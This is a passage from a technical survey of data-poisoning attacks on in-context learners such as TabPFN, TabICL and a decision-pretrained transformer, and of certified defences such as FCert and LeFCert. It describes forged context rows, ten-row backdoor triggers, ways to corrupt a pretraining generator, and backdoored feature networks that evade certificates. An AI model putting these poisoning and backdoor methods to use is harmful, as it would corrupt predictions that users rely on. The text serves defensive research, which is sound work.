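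The same calculation predicts that a genuine duplicate with the true label would cancel one false copy, and this happened in the experiment. Seventeen target rows had such duplicates in their contexts, and a single false copy did not flip the prediction for any of them in either model. One of these rows had 708 duplicates, and five false copies had no effect on it.

The argument explains the models' behaviour but doesn't make it safe. A Bayesian who knew that someone might be forging rows would not treat label errors as independent, and would be suspicious of three identical rows with the same surprising label. Ordinary pretraining on random tables doesn't teach a model to account for forged rows.

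### Two routes to the same wrong answer

The copy works differently inside the two models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied the same TabICLv2 and an older version of TabPFN, TabPFNv2, without this attack. They found that TabICLv2 behaves almost like a prototypical network. Averaging the final feature vectors of each class in the context and choosing the nearest average gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the model itself. TabPFNv2 takes something close to a weighted vote over the labels of individual rows. Replacing the attention weights in the layer that does this with equal ones lowered accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. Transplanting either rule into the other model lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 points.

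A real prototypical network would resist Alparslan's attack. If each class has 1,200 rows, one mislabelled row has a weight of about 1/1,200 in the class average, so the average barely moves. The averages in TabICL also barely moved, but the target row's feature vector changed, because the network computes it after reading the context, which includes the mislabelled copy. One copy rotated the vectors of flipped rows by roughly 40 degrees, and five copies by roughly 60. Before the attack, about one of a target row's 25 nearest genuine neighbours belonged to the wrong class. For flipped rows, one copy raised this to almost 21.

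The class averages only approximately explain TabICL's decisions. With one copy, about a quarter of the flipped rows were still closer in angle to the average of their true class, because the model's last layers use the whole vector, not just its distances to the two averages.

In TabPFN-3.5, the vote can be measured directly, because the weight on the wrong label equals its predicted probability. For the rows whose predictions were flipped by one copy, genuine rows of the wrong class had 11% of the weight before the attack. Afterwards, the copy had 31% and those genuine rows had 45%, which left 23% for the true class. If the copy had taken its 31% and the other rows had shared the rest in their old proportions, the wrong class would have had only about 39% and lost the vote. The false copy therefore also made the model give more weight to genuine rows with the same label. With three copies,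 the false rows had 72% of the weight, which was usually enough to flip the prediction without this shift. Alparslan observed these weights but didn't intervene on them, so the mechanism behind the shift is still unknown.

One false copy had the largest weight of any row for 83% of the flipped predictions in TabPFN. If the operator logs the context behind each prediction, an investigator could sensibly start with the most heavily weighted rows, even after the attacker has deleted the copy from the table. Alparslan also tested a simple check for context rows that exactly match the query. It caught every false copy and flagged about 2% of ordinary rows. An attacker could evade it by changing one feature slightly, but the experiments didn't measure how well such near-copies work.

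Biloš's group also tried attacks meant to lower accuracy on all queries, but these were much weaker. Flipping the labels of the context rows that lie closest on average to all the others lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for TabPFNv2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2. Inserting mislabelled examples at the centres of the classes changed accuracy by 0.3 points or less, which is within the range of chance. A single copy of the target row had a stronger effect, which suggests that the position of the corrupted examples matters more than their number, though only for an attacker who knows which row to target.

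### Backdoor rows, flipped labels and genuine rows

Nassiri and colleagues compared their ten-row backdoor with other ways of corrupting the same 2,000-row context. Each context had equal numbers of harmless and malicious rows, and they repeated every experiment five times with 1,000 test rows. The results below are for CIC-IDS2017, a standard network traffic dataset.

| What the attacker does | What the figure measures | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
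|---|---|---|---|
| adds a trigger to 10 rows and labels them harmless | triggered malicious traffic classed as harmless | 96% | 99.7% |
| relabels malicious rows as harmless, 5% budget | accuracy on clean traffic | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| the same, 10% budget | accuracy on clean traffic | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| the same, 20% budget | accuracy on clean traffic | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| fills 20% of the context with genuine rows near the other class | accuracy on clean traffic | 99.6% | 99.7% |

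With 40 backdoor rows instead of 10, both models classified all triggered traffic as harmless. With 400 backdoor rows, they still classified more than 99.8% of clean traffic correctly. Moving the trigger to other columns made little difference.

Ten backdoor rows can have such a large effect partly because the trigger sets a few of their features to ten standard deviations above the average, where no genuine row contradicts them. A relabelled malicious row sits among many similar rows that still have the correct label, so it faces much more competing evidence in the calculation above. The trigger's extreme values also make it easy to catch by checking the range of each feature.

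Flipping labels seriously reduced accuracy only for TabICL, and only at the largest budget. TabICL's accuracy at that budget varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. On a second collection, of traffic from internet-connected devices, TabICL's accuracy at the same budget was 86.9%, compared with 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5.

The comparison with conventional models is less informative than it looks because, in the label and backdoor tests, Nassiri's group trained XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, on the clean version of the rows. Its backdoor success rate of zero shows that the trigger by itself doesn't fool XGBoost, but is no evidence that XGBoost would resist poisoned training data. Alparslan's random forest did train on the false rows, and its results suggest that conventional models may do no better.

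The search by Agarwal's group found genuine photographs that lowered accuracy below chance. The last row of the table reports a similar attack on tabular data, in which the attacker could fill part of the context with the genuine, correctly labelled rows closest to a row of the other class. This caused no systematic harm at any budget up to 20%, even on the tenth of test rows nearest to the other class.

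There are good reasons not to expect a similar collapse. Nassiri's attacker controlled at most 400 of the 2,000 rows, with the rest sampled at random, whereas the image search could replace all five photographs per class in the support set. The image search also tested each candidate on labelled queries and kept the most harmful, while Nassiri's attacker used a fixed rule and never tested the result. The rule itself may have been poor, because it measured distance on unscaled features, so a column with large numbers could determine which rows counted as close. The classes were also easy to separate, since random rows gave about 99.8% accuracy. Nassiri and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one selection rule.

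### Corrupting the pretraining tables

The meta-training attack on these models would go through the pretraining tables. A program generates most of them, so instead of uploading bad examples to a website for the developer to collect, the attacker would need to change the generator or its settings, or alter the finished weights, as the backdoor attacks on language models did. The attack would reach much further than a poisoned row, because everyone who downloads the model would get θ′, whatever table they use it on.

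The calculation with label errors suggests one form this could take. If the attacker changes the generator so that mislabelled rows are ten times rarer, the model learns to give each row more weight. Its accuracy on clean tables might hardly change, or even improve, but a later attack on the context would need fewer false rows to flip a prediction. This is a case of the joint attack defined earlier, and testing the model only on clean contexts would miss it.

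It is not yet known how strongly the generator influences such behaviour. Biloš and colleagues kept the pretraining mixture fixed, and they suggest varying it to find out which behaviours come from the data and which from the architecture. A developer could also change the mixture as a defence, by generating tables with more label errors or deliberately forged rows, much as Anwar's group trained on altered prompts. A model that is influenced less by each row would probably also learn more slowly from clean tables.

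### When the agent collects its own context

In reinforcement learning, the context is a record of the agent's own actions and rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns in pretraining to predict the best action from such a record. After deployment, an attacker falsifies each reward with probability ε. The attacker tries to minimise the true total reward and incurs a penalty if the false rewards differ from the true ones by more than a budget B.

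Unlike the table attacks, this one has no clean S to start from. A false reward changes the agent's next action, which changes what it observes next, so early corruption also affects later rows that the attacker leaves alone. The experimenter also has to score the agent on the true rewards, since the attack corrupts the observed ones.

In the main test, the agent chose 500 times among five options with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1, and the attacker falsified 40% of the rewards. The figures are regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

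| Learner | No attack | Attack designed against this learner |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, a classical method | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 |

Suppose an attacker can falsify 40% of the rewards a learner sees. The best option pays 0.9 on average and another pays 0.5. The attacker subtracts 2 from the rewards it falsifies for the best option and adds 2 to those for the other. The observed averages become 0.1 and 1.3, so a learner that relies on averages switches to the worse option. But the rewards for the best option fall into two groups, around 0.9 and around −1.1, and a learner that knows true averages lie between 0 and 1 can tell which group to ignore. The researchers think the trained network does well partly because it has similarly learned which tasks are plausible.

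Their adversarial training uses a separate attacker for each of 200 practice tasks and trains the agent to find the best action despite the attacks. The protection depends on the kind of attacker. Against an attacker that adapts to the agent's past behaviour, regret rose to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised regret under the simpler attack from 22.8 to 38.0 in the same set of tests. Against random false rewards, the adversarially trained agent did no better than the ordinary one.

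Unlike the damage from the reward attack on MAML described earlier, the damage from this attack does not carry over to a new task if the agent starts that task with an empty record.

### A clean context and an altered query

In the attacks by Djilani and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker may know both the weights and the context but alters only the row to be predicted. These are therefore query attacks under the two questions that separate the stages, even though the victim is an in-context learner.

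The attack combines gradient steps with a search and respects the constraints of each dataset, so that an altered credit application can't, for example, contain a negative salary. TabPFNv2's accuracy on the attacked class fell from 59.7% to 9.0% for credit applications, from 97.1% to 25.2% for web addresses and from 70.7% to 30.8% for hospital records. TabICL's accuracy fell similarly. In-context learning doesn't protect against the attack, but it isn't the cause of the weakness either, since XGBoost's accuracy on credit applications fell to 10.3%. The most robust conventional network kept 52.6% on the same data.

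The researchers' defence does change the context. They repeatedly replace context rows with adversarially altered versions that keep their correct labels, while the model's weights stay fixed. On credit applications, this raised accuracy under attack from about 10% to 41.2%, more than they gained by adversarially fine-tuning the weights. It is a support-set attack in reverse, since the operator looks for the S′ that makes the worst altered query do the least harm:

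min over S′ in B(S) of the average over queries of [max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′; A(θ, S′)), y)].

With a live context, a query attack can also become a support-set attack, even if the attacker has no write access. Suppose an applicant alters a credit application so that the model approves it, and the bank stores the application in its table with the outcome "approved". The next day, that row is part of the context, and its misleading label can influence predictions for similar applicants. The bank can prevent this by adding rows only once it knows the real outcome, such as whether the applicant repaid the loan.

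## Proving that no permitted attack succeeds

Adversarial training protected the in-context agent mainly against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Testing can always miss an attack that works, because an experimenter can try only some of the corrupted support sets in B(S). A certificate is a proof that no support set in B(S) changes a given prediction.

### From one bad support set to all of them

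An attacker needs only one S′ in B(S) that changes the model's answer to a query x. A guarantee has to hold for every S′. Write B_T(S) for the support sets that an attacker can produce by corrupting at most T examples, and let f return the predicted label. The certified poisoning size of x is

T\*(x) = the largest T for which f(x; A(θ, S′)) = f(x; A(θ, S)) for all S′ in B_T(S).

Each query has its own T\*. A typical wren may keep its label after any two alterations, while an odd-looking one may lose it after one. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a certifying learner as outputting a label together with such a number, and notes that 0 is always valid but not useful. Gao and colleagues had formally defined certifying learners a year earlier.

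The definition says that the prediction stays the same, not that it is right. A classifier that answers "wren" to everything has an unlimited T\*. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at T, the share of queries that the model labels correctly and whose T\* is at least T. It bounds the worst case from below, while any real attack bounds it from above:

certified accuracy at T ≤ accuracy under the worst attack in B_T(S) ≤ accuracy under any attack that somebody runs.

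The biologist can compute the certificate T\* from the photographs that arrived, without the clean set, which may no longer exist. Replacing photographs is symmetric, so if the received set S′ differs from the clean set S in at most T photographs, S also differs from S′ in at most T. If T\* computed around S′ is at least T, the clean set would have given the same answer.

### FCert, step by step

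FCert, by Wang and colleagues, was the first certified defence for few-shot classification. It defends against an attacker who knows the clean support set, the algorithm and all the model's parameters, and who may replace support examples with anything, as long as every class still has K examples. Wang and colleagues call altering T support examples in total a group attack, and altering T in every class an individual attack.

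The classifier relies on a large pre-trained network g that turns images into feature vectors, and it never changes g. For each query, it takes four steps:

1. It measures the distance from the query's feature vector to that of every support example.
2. Within each class, it sorts the K distances from smallest to largest, d₁ ≤ … ≤ d_K.
3. It discards the K′ smallest and the K′ largest and averages the rest, which gives the class's robust distance R.
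4. It predicts the class with the smallest R.

Suppose K = 3 and K′ = 1, so that FCert uses only the middle distance for each class. A query lies at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 from the three wren photographs and 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 from the three robin photographs. The robust distances are 1.2 for wren and 2.3 for robin, so FCert classifies the query as a wren.

Now suppose an attacker can replace one photograph in each class. To push the wrens away, the attacker replaces the closest one with an image very far from the query. The sorted distances become 1.2, 1.4 and a huge number, so the middle one is 1.4. To pull the robins closer, the attacker replaces the farthest one with an image right next to the query. The distances become 0, 2.0 and 2.3, so the middle one is 2.0. No other replacement does better, so the wrens' robust distance is at most 1.4 and the robins' is at least 2.0. This proves,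 without a search through the permitted support sets, that the answer stays "wren" for all of them.

In general, T alterations in a class can at worst slide the averaged window by T places:

upper bound for the predicted class = average of d_i for i from K′ + 1 + T to K − K′ + T

lower bound for a rival class = average of d_i for i from K′ + 1 − T to K − K′ − T

Both formulas require T ≤ K′. FCert increases T until the upper bound reaches the lowest of the rivals' lower bounds, and T\* is the last value before it does. In a group attack, the attacker gains most by concentrating on the predicted class and one rival, so FCert checks every way of splitting T between the two.

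The same query can have different certificates for the two attacks. With K = 5 and K′ = 2, suppose the wren distances are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1, and the robin distances are 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.9. Two alterations in each class can raise the middle wren distance to 2.1 and lower the middle robin distance to 1.9, so the individual certificate is 1. If the attacker has only two alterations in total, using both on the wrens brings the classes closest (2.1 against 2.4), and the group certificate is 2. The individual certificate is smaller but not weaker, since it allows an alteration in every class.

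A plain average lacks this protection because one extreme value can shift it by any amount, whereas the trimmed version discards that value. In the three-photograph example, the average distance is 1.2 for the wrens and 2.3 for the robins. If the attacker replaces the closest wren photograph with one at distance 4.4, the wren average rises to 2.33 and the answer changes to "robin".

### Why the bound cannot be improved

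Wang's group proves that T\* is tight. For every query, some attack with T\* + 1 alterations changes FCert's answer or produces a tie.

The proof also shows that the attacker can reach the worst case by copying the farthest wren photograph over one of the others, without needing an image at a huge distance. In the example, the wren distances become 1.0, 1.4 and 1.4, so the middle one equals the upper bound of 1.4. Adding a second copy of the closest robin likewise brings the robins' middle distance down to 2.0. As long as T doesn't exceed K′, the worst case requires only duplicates of genuine, correctly labelled photographs already in the set. The certificates are therefore not made pessimistic by the fact that real images can't reach extreme feature values.

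Tightness is a property of FCert's own rule, however. A different classifier could have a larger T\* on the same photographs.

### How many predictions the proof covers

By default, K′ is (K − 1)/2 rounded down. Tasks with one or two photographs per class therefore get no certificate, while five photographs per class allow two alterations per class and ten allow four. The search for bad genuine photographs by Agarwal's group could replace all five images of every class, well above the limit of two.

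Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three image datasets, with features from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, and reported that it certified more predictions than any earlier method. Its certified accuracy was also higher than the accuracy of prototypical networks and linear classifiers under one attack, which gives support images the same features as the query. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any permitted attack, while accuracy under one attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest, so FCert would be more accurate than the other two methods even if each faced its strongest permitted attack. On the bird photographs with CLIP, FCert took about as long as a prototypical network.

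*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* reports exact figures from an independent run on 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP. T is the number of altered photographs in the whole support set of 50. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), an older defence, splits the support set into groups, builds a classifier from each and takes a vote, so T alterations can corrupt at most T votes.

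| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |

FCert's lead over DPA is less clear here than in its own paper. Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so one query changes it by two points, and a four-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The figure drops to zero at T = 5 because, with ten photographs per class, FCert discards four at each end and so has no guarantee against a fifth alteration.

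A zero in this table means that the proof no longer guarantees any accuracy, though accuracy under a real attack may be higher. Wang's group attacked FCert directly in one test with 15 classes of birds, 15 photographs per class and K′ = 5. FCert scored 98.0% without an attack and 94.0% when the attacker altered four photographs in each class, or 60 of the 225. With six altered per class, one more than the trimming allows for, accuracy was still 53.6%, and with eight it was 0%.

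### Using the names of the classes

CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so it can also turn the phrase "a photo of a wren" into a feature vector and compare it with an image. An attacker who tampers with the photographs can't touch that phrase. LeFCert, the extension of FCert proposed in *Provably Robust Adaptation*, uses both. Its score for a class, where the lowest score wins, is

trimmed sum of distances from the query to the class's photographs + λ × (trimmed average distance from those photographs to the class name) × (distance from the query to the class name).

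The attacker can influence both trimmed quantities. LeFCert bounds each as FCert does, then adds the two worst cases. The resulting certificate is valid, but it may understate the classifier's robustness because one set of altered photographs may not achieve both worst cases at once.

The weight on the class name is supposed to be larger when the photographs agree with the name, but the formula defines it as an average distance, so it is larger when they disagree. The method works anyway, perhaps because a class whose photographs match its name still gets a lower score.

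With three altered photographs, LeFCert certified 96% of predictions on CIFAR-FS, 92% on tieredImageNet and 84% on CUB, compared with 72%, 70% and 66% for FCert. These gaps are too large to be explained by testing on only 50 queries. However, it's unclear how much of LeFCert's robustness comes from how it uses the photographs and how much from relying on them less. A classifier that used only the class names would be unaffected by any change to the photographs, and the tables of results don't include one for comparison. LeFCert's advantage would presumably shrink on tasks whose class names give CLIP no useful information, such as part numbers in a factory.

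A variant called LeFCert-LD assumes a weaker attacker, who alters T photographs by only a small amount each. It adds random noise to every image 1,000 times, removes the noise with an image-generating model and averages the resulting feature vectors. This averaging puts a small, known limit on how far a small change to a photograph can move its features, so the certificate can extend beyond the point where trimming fails.

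| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-LD | 68% | 38% | 24% | 6% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-LD | 96% | 74% | 62% | 48% |
| CUB (birds) | LeFCert | 96% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | LeFCert-LD | 90% | 70% | 54% | 28% |

The attacker may change each image only slightly, with the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255, as in several attacks described earlier, gives about 12, more than a hundred times the limit. In an image file with 256 levels per value, the attacker could alter about 650 of the 150,528 values by one level each. So the 48% at T = 7 is a guarantee against an attacker much weaker than any in the published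 experiments. Computing the guarantee is also slow, taking about an hour for 50 queries on tieredImageNet.

The last variant, LeFCert-C, assumes that the attacker uses one corrupted support set for all the queries, whereas ordinary certificates treat each query separately, as if the attacker could prepare a fresh S′ for each one. LeFCert-C goes through every way of dividing T alterations among the classes, counts the predictions that each division puts at risk, and reports the worst total. With T = 4, this raised certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet, while FCert had 37% and 49%, respectively. These figures come from a single task per dataset with 100 queries per class, so they are weak evidence about other sets of five classes. The collective certificate suits the biologist's photographs, but a live table needs the separate certificates because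 an attacker could change it between queries.

### A ceiling for every defence

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a set of N. They prove this for several kinds of problem, including those with perfect features, where the learner can already group the examples correctly and only has to learn each group's label. In that case, n is on the order of the number of classes.

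For the 5-way 5-shot task, N/n is about 25/5 = 5, and the exact limit can be worked out. Suppose an attacker replaces three of the wren photographs with robins and two of the robin photographs with wrens. Each of the two labels now covers two wrens and three robins, so the labels are interchangeable and no learner can tell from the photographs which one means wren. Five alterations are therefore always enough, but four are not, because a learner can count which label the wrens carry most often. That label starts with a lead of five, and each alteration reduces the lead by at most one.

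FCert certifies at most two alterations in a group attack on this task, half of what is possible with perfect features. Against individual attacks, it already certifies as many alterations as possible, since three per class would allow the swap above. Using class names can overcome this limit, because a model that has learned from captions what wrens look like doesn't depend on the labels to identify one.

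The conjecture also gives a reason to expect good pre-training to help against poisoning, since better features reduce n and so raise N/n. In the experiments on ordinary classifiers, changing the data augmentation so that DPA's voters learned from fewer examples doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without lowering accuracy.

### Attackers who watch the learner

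All these certificates assume that the learner adapts once to a finished support set. If a system keeps learning from its users, an attacker can see the effect of each bad example before choosing the next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies learners against such attacks. In its model, each new example comes from the attacker with probability ε. The attacker knows the full history of the learner's parameters and may choose any example within fixed bounds.

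No single prediction stays certified for ever in such a system, so the guarantee is about the average loss over the long run. Write θ for the current parameters, z for the attacker's example and θ′ for the parameters after the next update. For any function h,

long-run average loss ≤ max over θ and z of [expected h(θ′) + loss(θ) − h(θ)].

This is because the changes in h from step to step add up to the last value of h minus the first, which contributes almost nothing to the average over a long run as long as h stays bounded. Adding these changes to the loss therefore leaves the long-run average the same, and an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

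A good choice of h makes the bound useful. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity whose true value is always 0, moving its estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards each new example. The attacker's examples can be at most 1, and the loss is θ itself, which the attacker wants to be high. With h(θ) = θ/η, everything in the brackets cancels except εz. The estimate is therefore at most ε on average, or 0.05 when the attacker supplies 5% of the examples, however the attacker reacts to what they see. An attacker who always sends 1 reaches this bound exactly.

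Bose and colleagues use more complicated versions of h to cover squared errors in 20 dimensions and linear classifiers of images. With 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, none of their simulated attacks did more damage than the certified limit. They also used the certificates to choose the learner's settings, tuning a classifier on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9 and then using the same settings to tell 1 from 7. This uses meta-learning as a defence, because the practice tasks determine how cautiously the system learns. The method has not yet been extended to deep networks, so it does not cover a language model that developers continually update on user feedback.

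Other certificates cover a single training run by gradient steps, which FCert doesn't cover because it never changes g. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who change every example slightly and attackers who change a few examples without limit. MAML's adaptation would need this kind of guarantee. For text generators, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates the smallest number of poisoned training examples that could make a model produce a chosen harmful phrase. By these certificates, fine-tuning on example answers is much safer than direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

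### What the proofs take for granted

A robustness proof covers only the attacks it permits. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer, which learns linear regression from examples in its context, stays accurate when test tasks differ from the expected ones. The shift it can tolerate grows with the square root of the size of its attention heads. Anwar's group proved that an attacker who replaces one context example can force a very similar model to output any number. The theorems don't conflict, because the adversary in *Bigger Is Safer* chooses which tasks appear but can't corrupt the examples in the context. Someone who read only that larger models are provably more robust could easily expect protection against false examples, which the theorem doesn't offer.

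FCert and LeFCert allow arbitrary changes to the support set, so they also cover every subtler change to the same number of photographs. But they assume that the attacker doesn't change the query or the feature network. The formula for T\* uses the same θ on both sides, so if an attacker has already corrupted θ, the certificate compares two predictions of the corrupted model.

Suppose the network that computes the features contains a backdoor, so that a small patch in a photograph moves any bird's features towards the wrens'. The biologist photographs a robin with the patch in the corner. Its distances might be 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 to the wrens and 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 to the robins, as in the first example. FCert classifies the robin as a wren and correctly certifies that no single alteration in each class would change this. The support set may be clean, and the certificate may be as strong as for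 a genuine wren.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they trust whoever supplies the network. They argue that known attacks on pre-training either affect only a few chosen inputs or require corrupting the whole dataset. This argument leaves out backdoors, which work on any input with the trigger. According to *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification*, earlier experiments planted backdoors with as little as 0.01% of the training data. Wang's group leaves a certificate for a compromised network to future work. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a practical defence for cases where both the network and the new data may be poisoned. It selects a small set of examples that it considers clean, uses them to find trustworthy neurons, and gradually trains on more of the data. The user gets a cleaned model but no counterpart to T\*. The nearest proof for the training stage is still the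 one by Kong's group for corrupted tasks, which applies to linear regression, not to a network that recognises birds.
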